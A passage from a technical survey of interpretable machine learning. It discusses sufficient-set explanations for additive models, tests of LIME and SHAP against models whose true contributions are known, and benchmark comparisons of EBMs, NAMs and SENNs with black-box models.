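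Additivity helps most in finding the smallest sufficient set. For an ordinary neural network, deciding whether a sufficient set of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because one has to choose a set and then check that no change to the other features alters the decision. In a NAM, one can choose the set by sorting the features, so the problem is in Δ₂ᵖ.

### When terms depend on several features

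Refaeli and colleagues examined whether this advantage holds when features interact. Suppose a model includes the term x₁x₂, both features are 0 in this case, and each can vary between −2 and 2. Freeing either feature alone changes nothing, because the product stays 0. Freeing both can lower the score by 4, so a program can no longer sort the features' individual drops and add them up to find the total.

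Refaeli and colleagues state that, for some fixed limit on the number of features per term, finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, as it is for an ordinary network. The theorem does not specify that limit, so it does not by itself show whether the problem is this hard for pairs, the interactions most additive models use. They describe the result as requiring exponentially many verifier queries in the worst case. The theorem itself rules out a method with a polynomial number of queries, unless Σ₂ᵖ and Δ₂ᵖ are the same class.

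The printed proof has a gap. It uses logical formulas made of several alternatives, each a list of conditions on at most d variables, but also requires one alternative to mention every variable. The whole formula could then have at most d variables, few enough for a computer to try every set of them. The gap looks repairable by applying the limit only to the other alternatives, because ordinary one-feature terms can check a list of any length by adding a point for each condition that holds.

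Refaeli and colleagues found two ways to make the problem manageable. One is to require more of an explanation. They call a set strongly sufficient if the decision holds even when each term can choose its own values for the free features. Their example has three yes-or-no features and two terms, one for features 1 and 2 and one for features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 are fixed and feature 2 is free:

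| Value of feature 2 | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 either way, so fixing features 1 and 3 is sufficient. It is not strongly sufficient, because the first term could use 0 while the second uses 1, which gives −4, even though no real case could have both values at once. This stricter test is useful because the largest drops of the terms add up again. The verifier bounds the drop for each term and each choice of free features within it, and an optimisation program finds the smallest set of fixed features that keeps the total within the score's margin. The program runs once with the upper bounds and once with the lower bounds. If the two answers have different sizes, the verifier narrows the bounds and the program runs again.

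The other way is to limit how the terms overlap. Terms that share a feature, directly or through a chain of other terms, form one block. Different blocks have no features in common, so choosing values separately for each block doesn't change the result, and the same algorithm finds the true smallest sufficient set. The amount of computation rises steeply with the size of the largest block, because the algorithm tries every choice of free features within it.

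### Results with pairs of features

Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine datasets, letting free features move by 0.1. The table gives some results for models with pair terms in small blocks. It shows the average explanation size as a percentage of all features and the average time in seconds.

| Dataset | Block method | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
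| HELOC | 21.1%, 710 | 55.2%, 2,991 | 62.3%, 3,216 |
| German credit | 31.3%, 216 | 66.3%, 3,064 | 54.8%, 1,620 |
| COMPAS | 19.7%, 40 | 31.5%, 1,334 | 23.7%, 168 |
| California houses | 15.7%, 50 | 16.9%, 10 | 15.8%, 10 |

On HELOC, which has 22 features, the block method needed between four and five features on average, and the first greedy method needed about twelve. But the differences are largest where the greedy methods took close to an hour, which was the time limit in at least some of these experiments. Many of those runs probably hit the limit before finishing, so the table partly measures speed. On the California data, where the greedy methods took about ten seconds, they needed only slightly more features than the block method.

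The stricter test makes explanations somewhat larger. In models with every possible pair term, it gave the smallest average explanation on only four of the nine datasets. On two datasets with eight features each, Refaeli and colleagues could compare it with an exhaustive search for ordinary sufficient sets. The stricter test's explanations averaged 0.82 features for diabetes and 1.57 for California houses, compared with 0.62 and 1.26 for the exhaustive search. The diabetes averages are below one because for many patients no change within the bounds could reverse the decision, so the smallest explanation is empty.

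For one patient whom a model classified as free of heart disease, the strict method returned five features: chest pain type, two features of the heart's electrical activity, chest pain during exercise, and thalassemia, a blood disorder. A greedy method returned eight. Refaeli and colleagues write that no four-feature explanation exists, but their method proves this only for strongly sufficient sets, and their own three-feature example shows that a set can fail the strict test and still be sufficient. The result also depends on the narrow bounds. When free features could take any value in the range of the training data, the average explanation on this dataset grew from 29 to 61 percent of the features.

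The block method is exact, but it works only if the interactions form small blocks. To test this, Refaeli and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the diabetes and heart disease data, detected the most important interactions, and built additive models using only those interactions. The blocks had at most four features, and accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Larger terms soon become impractical. On bike rental data, the method solved essentially every case with terms of two or three features, but only 32 percent of cases within an hour when terms could have four.

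## Testing LIME and SHAP on models whose answer is known

Researchers can use an additive model to test post-hoc explanations because its true contributions are known. They give LIME or SHAP access only to the model's outputs, then compare the explanation with those contributions.

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) contrast this test with two weaker ones. Some researchers compare explanations with what people marked as important, which measures only whether an explanation looks plausible. Others generate data in which certain features determine the label, as Lobet and Chiaromonte did with their triangles, but an accurate model may have learned a different rule from the one that generated the data. An additive model avoids this problem because the correct answer comes from the model itself.

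### What SHAP should return

SHAP treats the features as if they became known one at a time. Let v(T) be the model's average output when only the features in the set T are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in T come before i, so the fractions add up to 1.

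To compute v(T), the software has to fill in the unknown features. Suppose it draws their values from the data without regard to the known ones. In an additive model, each known feature j then contributes fⱼ(xⱼ), and each unknown feature k contributes the average of its curve, E[fₖ]:

v(T) = β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ E[fₖ].

Adding feature i to T replaces E[fᵢ] with fᵢ(xᵢ) and changes nothing else. The difference is the same for every T, so

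φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ].

The curves of a NAM average zero after centring, so its SHAP values are the heights of its curves. This holds even if the features are correlated, as Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. For the borrower whose contributions to the log-odds were +1.1, +0.4 and −0.6, SHAP should return exactly those numbers, provided it explains the log-odds rather than the probability and fills in unknown features from the training data.

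### Two ways to fill in the unknown features

The derivation depends on drawing the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which gives marginal Shapley values. Drawing only values that are likely given the known features gives conditional Shapley values instead. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how far the two kinds of Shapley value can differ. Their model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, ignores x₂. In the data, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two features are always equal. The table shows the calculation when both are 1.

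| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

Anyone who learns that x₂ is 1 also learns that x₁ is 1, so the conditional version gives x₂ half the credit even though the model never uses it. Janzing and colleagues consider this an error. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what would happen if someone changed one input and left the others alone. Changing x₂ would not affect the output. How the features influence one another in the outside world does not matter here, because only the model is under study.

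Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal averages as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal averages are the right quantity, and that it is a mistake to try to "improve" the approximation by estimating the conditional averages more closely.

Others think the conditional version answers a different question. The marginal calculation feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the model's outputs for these may be arbitrary. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, argue that marginal values give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistical structure of the data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which uses knowledge of how the features cause one another and separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect.

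The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on what the user wants to know. In the dispute over COMPAS, someone asking whether the formula uses race needs the marginal values, because conditional values could attribute part of the score to race through its correlation with other features, even if the formula never used it. The conditional values are needed to find out what a person's race reveals about their likely score.

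Only marginal Shapley values can be checked against an additive model's curves. Bordt and von Luxburg consider the model x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean zero and their correlation is ρ. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is (1 + ρ/2)x₂ − (ρ/2)x₁. If ρ = 0.9, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this value is −0.45 even though x₂ adds 0 to the model's output, so conditional values would fail the test even if they were calculated perfectly.

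### Marking five explainers

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas with 2 to 1,024 features, some of which the formula ignored. The formulas combined operations such as squares, logarithms and products, and their interactions involved two or three features. They also trained spline GAMs and additive neural networks on the Boston housing, COMPAS and HELOC datasets. Unlike a standard NAM, these models could include terms with several features. For images, they trained a small network on shrunken MNIST digits, and each of the network's terms covered two pixels.

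They tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods. PDP takes a feature's effect from its partial dependence curve. MAPLE fits a local linear model and uses a random forest to identify similar training cases. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates the conditional averages.

The five methods report contributions in different forms, so Carmichael and Scheirer converted them to a common form. LIME reports slopes for rescaled features, so they scaled the slopes back and multiplied each by its feature's value. SHAP measures contributions from the average, so they added the average back. Some earlier studies had scored SHAP against the coefficients of a linear model, which SHAP would not reproduce even if calculated perfectly. SENN's stability comparison with LIME and SHAP had a similar mismatch.

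Interactions create another problem, because a model may have one term for two features while the explainer gives a separate number for each. The researchers' matching procedure, MatchEffects, links every model term to every explainer effect that shares a feature with it, then compares the totals within each linked group. For example, if the model has a joint term for features 1 and 2, the procedure adds the explainer's numbers for 1 and 2 and compares the sum with that term.

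The table gives the average cosine distance between the reported and true contributions. It is 0 when the two sets of contributions are in the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated. Doubling every contribution would not change this distance, so Carmichael and Scheirer also measured the ordinary (Euclidean) distance on the synthetic formulas.

| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
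|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, additive network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, additive network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| HELOC, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| HELOC, additive network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST, image network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

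SHAP was nearly perfect on the tabular data, while the other methods often had large errors. One feature in the Boston data is calculated from the share of Black residents in a town. The additive network used this feature, but MAPLE did not detect its effect, so an auditor who relied on MAPLE would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use it. SHAP also made errors on digits, and its worst explanation gave some contributions the wrong sign.

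The methods often failed to produce any explanation for the synthetic formulas. SHAP explained 91 percent of them, PDP 82, MAPLE 80, SHAPR 40 and LIME 39. LIME's altered inputs often fell outside the range in which a formula was defined, a problem that would rarely arise with a trained network. LIME also seemed to improve with more features only because the larger formulas it managed to explain were simple.

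### Which failures count

Some of these scores reflect the conversion from slopes to contributions as much as the explainer. If a feature's curve is x², its true contribution at x = 3 is 9, but multiplying the slope there, which is 6, by the feature's value gives 18. LIME could therefore find the slope perfectly and still score badly. The test shows that users should not read LIME's slopes as contributions, but it does not show that the slopes are wrong.

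PDP's poor results are more surprising, because the partial dependence curve of a feature without interactions is the model's own curve plus a constant. Carmichael and Scheirer describe a correction for SHAP's different starting point but none for PDP, so this constant may account for much of PDP's error. They observe that some of the explained curves had roughly the right shape but the wrong height.

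The researchers were surprised that SHAPR did worse than SHAP. Part of the gap is expected on the Boston data, because the features are correlated and SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values. For the synthetic formulas, the researchers drew the features independently, which makes conditional and marginal Shapley values equal, so SHAPR's errors there came from its estimates.

All five methods did worse as the formulas gained features and interactions. SHAP's errors must come from estimation, not from the definition of Shapley values. Within any group of features that shares no terms with the rest, marginal Shapley values add up to the group's part of the score minus that part's average. MatchEffects compares these group totals, so an exact calculation would have no error however the features interacted. The software summarised the data in 100 representative points, and some formulas have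 averages that are hard or impossible to estimate. In one of the worst examples, SHAP's cosine distance was 0.492 for a formula that includes x₄/x₁, which has no finite average if x₁ can be arbitrarily close to 0.

Because of the matching, the test also can't measure how an explainer divides an effect within a group. If one term contains every feature, any list of numbers with the right total gets a perfect mark. Carmichael and Scheirer recognise this and report a separate score for how closely the matched terms overlap. Selbæk and Hammer warn of the same problem in a different test, which predicts a new case's score by averaging the SHAP totals of similar cases. Since the model's prediction fixes each total, invented contributions with the same totals would predict the score equally well.

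### How SHAP divides an interaction

Bordt and von Luxburg work out what SHAP does inside such a group. They show that any function can be written as a sum of terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on. They also show that the rule for filling in unknown features determines each term. For example, the term for features i and j is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), where v(∅) is the average output with nothing known. A feature's Shapley value is its own term plus half of each pair term that includes it, a third of each triple term that includes it, and so on.

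The self-explaining lender model, (0.5d)·a + 0.3d, gives a simple example. Suppose missed payments (a) and debt (d) are independent and both average 1. For the borrower with a = 2 and d = 3, the score of 3.9 is 3.1 above the average of 0.8:

| Part of the score | Amount | Credited to missed payments | Credited to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Debt alone | 1.6 | – | 1.6 |
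| Both together | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP values | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

A user who sees only 1.0 and 2.1 cannot tell that a third of the difference came from an interaction, because an additive model could produce the same two numbers. A feature can even have a SHAP value of zero because interactions with opposite signs cancel.

The example also shows why SENNs make poor answer keys. In this model's own explanation, missed payments contribute 3.0 and debt contributes 0.9, or 2.5 and 0.6 after subtracting each product's average. SHAP gives different values, but neither list is wrong. Many sets of weights give the same function, so an explainer with access only to the outputs cannot recover the set that a particular SENN uses.

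Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which separate interactions from single-feature effects by also assigning numbers to groups of up to n features. They prove that, when computed with marginal averages, these values recover any GAM whose terms contain at most n features. Ordinary SHAP is the case n = 1, and n = 2 is enough for a GA²M. The values recover the model in one standard form, so a GA²M's heat maps may need purifying before they can be used as the correct answer.

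Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM without interactions on census data about commuting and ran SHAP with its default settings. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve, including its sudden steps. Higher-order interactions are much harder to compute because even ten features have 1,023 possible terms, and estimating them takes many samples. On artificial checkerboard functions, the researchers could estimate an interaction among three features precisely. They could detect one among seven but would have needed a prohibitive number of samples to measure it. With too few samples, the estimates showed false interactions among smaller groups of features.

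### Tests from 2026

SHAP does better than LIME in more recent results. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. They compared the EBM's own feature ranking with SHAP's and LIME's rankings for the same model, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

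SHAP's τ rose from 0.724 with 25 samples to 0.870 with 500, so the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 86 to 94 percent. LIME's τ stayed near 0.63, or about 81 percent of pairs, however many samples it used. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten strongest features, but their overlap figure of 0.45 suggests that it got about six right. That figure is the number of features in both LIME's top ten and the true top ten, divided by the number in either.

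This is a looser test than Carmichael and Scheirer's, because a ranking averaged over many people can be right when individual explanations are wrong. Even a perfect SHAP calculation might not reach a τ of 1, since the EBM includes pair terms, whose effects SHAP divides between features. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also compared SHAP values for an XGBoost model with the EBM's ranking and got 0.884. That figure is weak evidence about SHAP, because the two models may rely on different features.

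Selbæk and Hammer instead use explanations of known quality to test the measures used to grade explanations. They damaged explanations by a known amount, for instance by shuffling the heights of each curve among the feature's values, and checked whether six measures detected the damage. Infidelity, a standard measure of faithfulness, did not detect the shuffling. Two others, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged explanations better scores. Both favor explanations that concentrate on a few features, whether or not the model does.

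In their own test, which rebuilds a black box's predictions from the reported effects, partial dependence was slightly better than SHAP when the features were independent, and SHAP was better on real data with correlated features. The black boxes in this test could contain interactions, so a high score shows that an additive summary predicts well, but not that each contribution is correct. Carmichael and Scheirer found that the two are sometimes only weakly related. The rank correlation between an explainer's accuracy as a predictor and the correctness of its contributions ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across their datasets and models.

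### What a pass is worth

An explainer meant for any model should work on an additive one. If it fails there, and its numbers are meant to be contributions, users have good reason to distrust it on a black box. Passing is much weaker evidence that the explainer works. In an additive model, a feature changes the average output by the same amount whichever features are already known, so SHAP software could wrongly weight the orders in which features are revealed, or try only one order, and still return the right answer. The mistake would show on XOR. When both features are 1, each should get −0.25, but a program that tried only one order would give 0 to the first feature and −0.5 to the second.

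Enouen and Liu prove that conditional SHAP can answer every question about a class of models only if the models have no interactions, and they count overlapping information between correlated features as a kind of interaction. To check whether SHAP is suitable for a particular black box, they recommend training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they say SHAP can generally be trusted. Otherwise, they advise caution.

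Checking whether a GAM reproduces a model's predictions is better than comparing their accuracy, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, tended to be less accurate than a GAM but relied heavily on interactions. A GAM could therefore match the classifier's accuracy even though SHAP values left out most of how the classifier worked. Even when a GAM reproduces every prediction, conditional SHAP values can still be hard to interpret, as they were for the model x₁ + x₂ with correlated features.

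A correct explanation may also reveal very little about other cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the predictions a model could make on a random sample of other cases more than the explained prediction alone does. They prove that marginal SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and for GAMs whose curves are such trees.

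The GAM result holds even though SHAP reports each curve's height correctly, because it reports the height only at one person's exact values. If an applicant earns $41,250, a deep enough tree can give that income its own narrow step and take any value at $41,300. The SHAP value would be correct but would rule out nothing about the next applicant. Günther and colleagues show that the same problem remains with any finite number of explanations.

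This is a worst case, and few trained models behave so erratically. SHAP values become informative for a single tree of limited depth, because the tree has too few steps to have a separate one for each person. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying explanations together with information about how simple or stable the model is. Someone with a NAM can get that information from its curves, but a user who receives only SHAP values for a black box has to get it elsewhere.

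## How the two designs fare as baselines for accuracy

Someone choosing between a readable model and a black box needs to know how much accuracy they would lose with the readable one. Most of the accuracy figures so far come from people who designed one of the models they compared and had less reason to get the best performance from the others. For additive models, outside researchers have also run broad tests.

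### Additive models on 51 tables

For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. They tested sixteen models, including the EBM but not the NAM. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, allowing up to an hour for each. They agreed the range of settings with the designers of many of the models, including the EBM.

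The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, with each dataset counting as a match between every pair of models. A model rated 400 points above another should win ten times out of eleven. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000. The last column gives the rating for a weighted average of many versions of the same model with different settings.

| Model | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and averaged |
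|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Recent network for tables | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM | Recent network for tables | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 1317 | 1346 | 1414 |
| TorchMLP | Ordinary network | 1067 | 1223 | 1334 |
| EBM | Additive, readable | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
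| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |

Tuning adds only 34 points to the EBM's rating, compared with 180 for XGBoost and 244 for LightGBM. With default settings, the EBM is level with LightGBM and just behind XGBoost, so a researcher who skipped tuning might wrongly conclude that readability doesn't reduce accuracy. After tuning and averaging, the EBM should beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. It does much better against the ordinary network. After tuning, the two are level within a margin of error of about 25 points, and after averaging, the network is slightly ahead.

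Ratings depend on how often a model beats the others, not by how much, so Erickson and colleagues also report the percentage by which the best model's error on each dataset is lower than a given model's. The mean gap is 14.4 percent for the averaged EBM and 6.4 percent for the averaged RealMLP. If the best model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.900, these gaps would correspond to areas of about 0.883 and 0.893. A model can therefore lose most of its comparisons and still be only slightly less accurate, although whether a difference of 0.01 matters depends on the decision. The tuned EBM has a larger mean gap than the tuned ordinary network, 15.0 percent against 12.4, even though their ratings are level. This would happen if the EBM loses heavily on a few datasets, perhaps those with interactions among many features.

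TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, trained in advance so that it can make predictions for a new table after reading that table's training rows. Its rating understates its accuracy, because it could run on only 33 of the datasets, those with at most 10,000 training rows, and Erickson and colleagues filled in the default random forest's results for the rest. Some version of TabPFNv2 was still the most accurate entry on 16 datasets, compared with two for the EBM. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of 23 models on biomedical tables, includes the newer foundation models TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2. Its other neural networks are RealMLP, TabM and an ordinary network, so it does not test a NAM either.

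Erickson's team includes designers of RealMLP and TabPFNv2 but nobody who designed the EBM, so any bias would probably count against the EBM. However, the one-hour limit did not stop EBM training, which helped the EBM slightly. The tuned EBM was also faster, making a thousand predictions in 0.02 seconds, while the averaged RealMLP needed about 10 seconds.

The EBM's rating also roughly indicates where a NAM would rank, since the two were about equally accurate in Agarwal and colleagues' tests. But a standard NAM would probably rank lower because it lacks the pair terms that EBMs usually include.

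### Smaller gaps in other studies

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) systematically reviews 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. Neither kind consistently performed better, which agrees with the near tie between the EBM and the ordinary network in TabArena. Networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, though their advantage narrowed over time. GAMs remained competitive on smaller datasets. Any weaknesses in the papers, such as tuning one kind of model more carefully than the other, also affect the review's results.

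*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven GAMs with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets. After 68,500 training runs to tune and test the models, it concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that black boxes were the most accurate on 14 of the twenty datasets, but that strong GAMs came close. These results are good evidence that interpretable models often lose little accuracy. They are weaker evidence that interpretable models lose none, because 14 wins out of 20 is more than one would usually expect from two evenly matched groups.

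*GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier study by some of the same researchers. According to their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it compared five GAMs, including NAMs and EBMs, with six common models on twelve datasets. They found that modern GAMs as a group can be competitive with the other models, but this conclusion does not single out the NAM.

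These researchers are only partly independent, since three of Kruschel's co-authors helped design the IGANN, another GAM that computes its curves with neural networks, and Chang's team included a designer of the EBM. Chang and colleagues also compared the GAMs they tested with two unrestricted methods, a random forest and an XGBoost model with slightly deeper trees. Two versions of the EBM and the deeper XGBoost model did best on average over ten datasets. The EBM did much worse in TabArena, where its rivals were more heavily tuned.

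Billa and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for choosing a single readable baseline for a table of data. They tested nine readable methods for numerical targets and seven for yes-or-no targets on 216 datasets, with up to 50 tuning attempts each. The EBM came first on both kinds of target, and the IGANN, the NAM's closest relative in the study, was in the second group on both. On data that a straight-line model already described well, nearly all the methods for numerical targets were about equally accurate, except decision trees and a nearest-neighbour method. The EBM and the IGANN pulled ahead as the data became less linear. On such data, comparing a black box only with linear regression would exaggerate what the black box adds.

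### SENN as the model to beat

SENN has had fewer independent tests, and most come from people proposing a rival. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc used it as the main baseline for their design, FLINT, in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020). FLINT trains two models together. An ordinary network makes the predictions, and a second model, the interpreter, computes a few dozen concepts from some of that network's hidden layers and adds them up with weights that are fixed for each class.

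FLINT's highest accuracies come from its ordinary network, which is not interpretable. SENN is better compared with FLINT's interpreter, which predicted the same class as the network for 91 to 99 percent of images. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show how many percentage points each model lost when Parekh and colleagues shuffled each image's values among the concepts.

| Images | Ordinary network | SENN | FLINT interpreter | SENN's loss after shuffling | Interpreter's loss after shuffling |
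|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 98.9 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 0.5 | 87.6 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 90.4 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 10.9 | 76.6 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 84.7 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 17.5 | 74.4 |
| Sketches (QuickDraw) | 85.3 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 74.9 |

SENN matched the accuracy of FLINT's interpreter on digits and sketches but was less accurate on clothing and photographs. Parekh and colleagues gave both models the same number of concepts and passes through the data, but not always the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from an image. On digits and clothing, both used a small LeNet-style network. On photographs and sketches, SENN kept the older network from its 2018 paper, while FLINT used a ResNet18, which is deeper and more modern. SENN also ran with its default settings. Its 6.2-point deficit on photographs could therefore come from the backbone, the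 settings or the SENN design itself.

*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) removed one of these differences by giving every model a ResNet18 backbone. The paper's own model has two branches, one that classifies the image from all the backbone's features and one that classifies it from the concepts alone. For the results in this table, neither this model nor SENN used concept labels, but the concept bottleneck model in the last column did. The figures are accuracies in percent.

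| Images | SENN | Rival, concepts only | Rival, unrestricted branch | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 84.50 | 90.86 | 91.68 | – |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 58.55 | 59.73 | 65.09 | – |
| AwA2, 50 animals | 76.41 | 79.29 | 81.04 | 81.61 |
| CUB, 200 birds | 58.81 | 61.49 | 63.05 | 64.17 |

Sarkar and colleagues first report the accuracy of their model's unrestricted branch, which is 6.5 points higher than SENN's on ImageNet. When both models predict from their concepts alone, the gap shrinks to 1.2 points. Another table in the paper lists their model's concepts-only accuracy as 58.73%, which would leave almost no gap. The two branches disagree on about one ImageNet image in ten, and for those images the explanation supports a different answer from the one the model gives. SENN cannot have this problem because it has only one route to a prediction.

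On CIFAR-10, SENN was still about 7 points behind the unrestricted branch with the same backbone. It trailed the ordinary network by about as much in Parekh and colleagues' test, so its old backbone is probably not the only reason it does poorly on photographs.

The shuffling test is more damaging to SENN than any of the accuracy figures. On digits and sketches, SENN classified images almost as well when its concept values were shuffled. This can happen because the parametrizer sees the whole image. Suppose two concepts always have positive values, and the parametrizer gives them weights of 3 and 2 for the correct class and −1 and −2 for the other. The correct class then wins whatever the two values are. Zheng and colleagues' altered 9 pointed to the same weakness, but here it affects whole test sets, without any attack on the network. SENN's 98.4 percent accuracy on digits therefore describes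 the network as a whole and is hardly any evidence that its concepts are informative.

SENN also took four to nine times as long to train as FLINT, mainly because its stability penalty requires computing the gradient of the output with respect to the input at every step.

### What a fair comparison requires

Giving two models the same number of tuning attempts does not make a comparison fair if the allowed settings or computing limits hold one of them back. The IGANN's designers reported that it could outperform the EBM, especially on small datasets, but Billa and colleagues found that the EBM did better. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which did not allow the EBM to use pair terms. Excluding pair terms would be reasonable in a test of single-feature curves alone, but such a test does not show how accurate an EBM can be. Billa and colleagues' own set-up may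 have held back the IGANN. Every model ran on one processor core without a graphics card and had 300 seconds for its final training, and the IGANN often came close to that limit on yes-or-no targets.

The models should also be compared on the same data. Erickson and colleagues found that benchmarks often used the same name for versions of a dataset with different features, preparation or even targets, which made many comparisons across papers invalid. Published errors for NAMs on the California house prices range from about 0.56 to 0.62, a spread as large as many of the improvements reported for new models. The training labels should match too. The concept bottleneck model outperforms SENN on birds and animals partly because it was trained on human descriptions that SENN was not given.

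A readable model should also stay readable when its accuracy is compared with that of other models. Billa and colleagues limited decision trees to a depth of six, because deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. TabArena tuned models only for accuracy. Averaging many EBMs can add heat maps to the explanation, since each version may use different pairs of features. If the software averages classifiers' probabilities instead of their scores, the result is no longer a sum on the log-odds scale. The middle column of the TabArena table is therefore a better guide than the last column to what a person could read.

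Concept models with the same number of concepts can give explanations of different lengths. Parekh and colleagues counted how many concepts contributed noticeably to each prediction and found that SENN needed many more than FLINT, even though SENN's training penalised active concepts more strongly.

No accepted scale exists for comparing the readability of different kinds of model. Billa and colleagues chose not to rank their methods by readability, and note that decision trees scored low on the criteria Kruschel and colleagues tried, a result few people would accept. Sarkar and colleagues measured the distance between learned concepts and human labels, but concepts learned without labels have no fixed order or scale, so a difference such as 0.99 for SENN and 0.97 for their own model means little. Tests of a specific failure are more useful. Shuffling the concepts takes a few lines of code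 and would expose a model that ignores them. Asking people is better still, if they also judge the baseline. Parekh and colleagues asked twenty people whether descriptions of FLINT's concepts matched the pictures, and 77.5 percent of the answers for the correct descriptions were favourable, but they did not ask about SENN's concepts.

### Larger models

Sarkar and colleagues' ImageNet experiment shows that SENN can run on a large collection of photographs, although Sawada and Nakamura could not run the original SENN on their road scenes. With 100 concepts and 1,000 classes, a SENN computes 100,000 weights for each image. But the experiment used a ResNet18, which has only about 11 million parameters, far fewer than today's large vision models, and its accuracy of 58.55 percent is low for ImageNet.

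Input-dependent weights have scaled better than the SENN itself. Ji and colleagues place B-cos networks in the same family, except that their weights follow from the structure of the layers and need no gradient penalty. FaCT, which is built from such layers, worked on ImageNet with only a small loss of accuracy.

NAMs are harder to apply to images and text. Parekh and colleagues described them as suitable only for tabular data. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,528 curves, and none of them could detect a shape, because a shape depends on many pixels. Text has the same problem, because "not" reverses the effect of "good".

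Ji and colleagues list large language models as one direction for future research on self-interpretable networks. On tabular data, the linear rules that Eisenberg and colleagues fitted with the help of a large pretrained model were nearly as accurate as that model, which suggests that a model with weights specific to each case can perform about as well as a foundation model.
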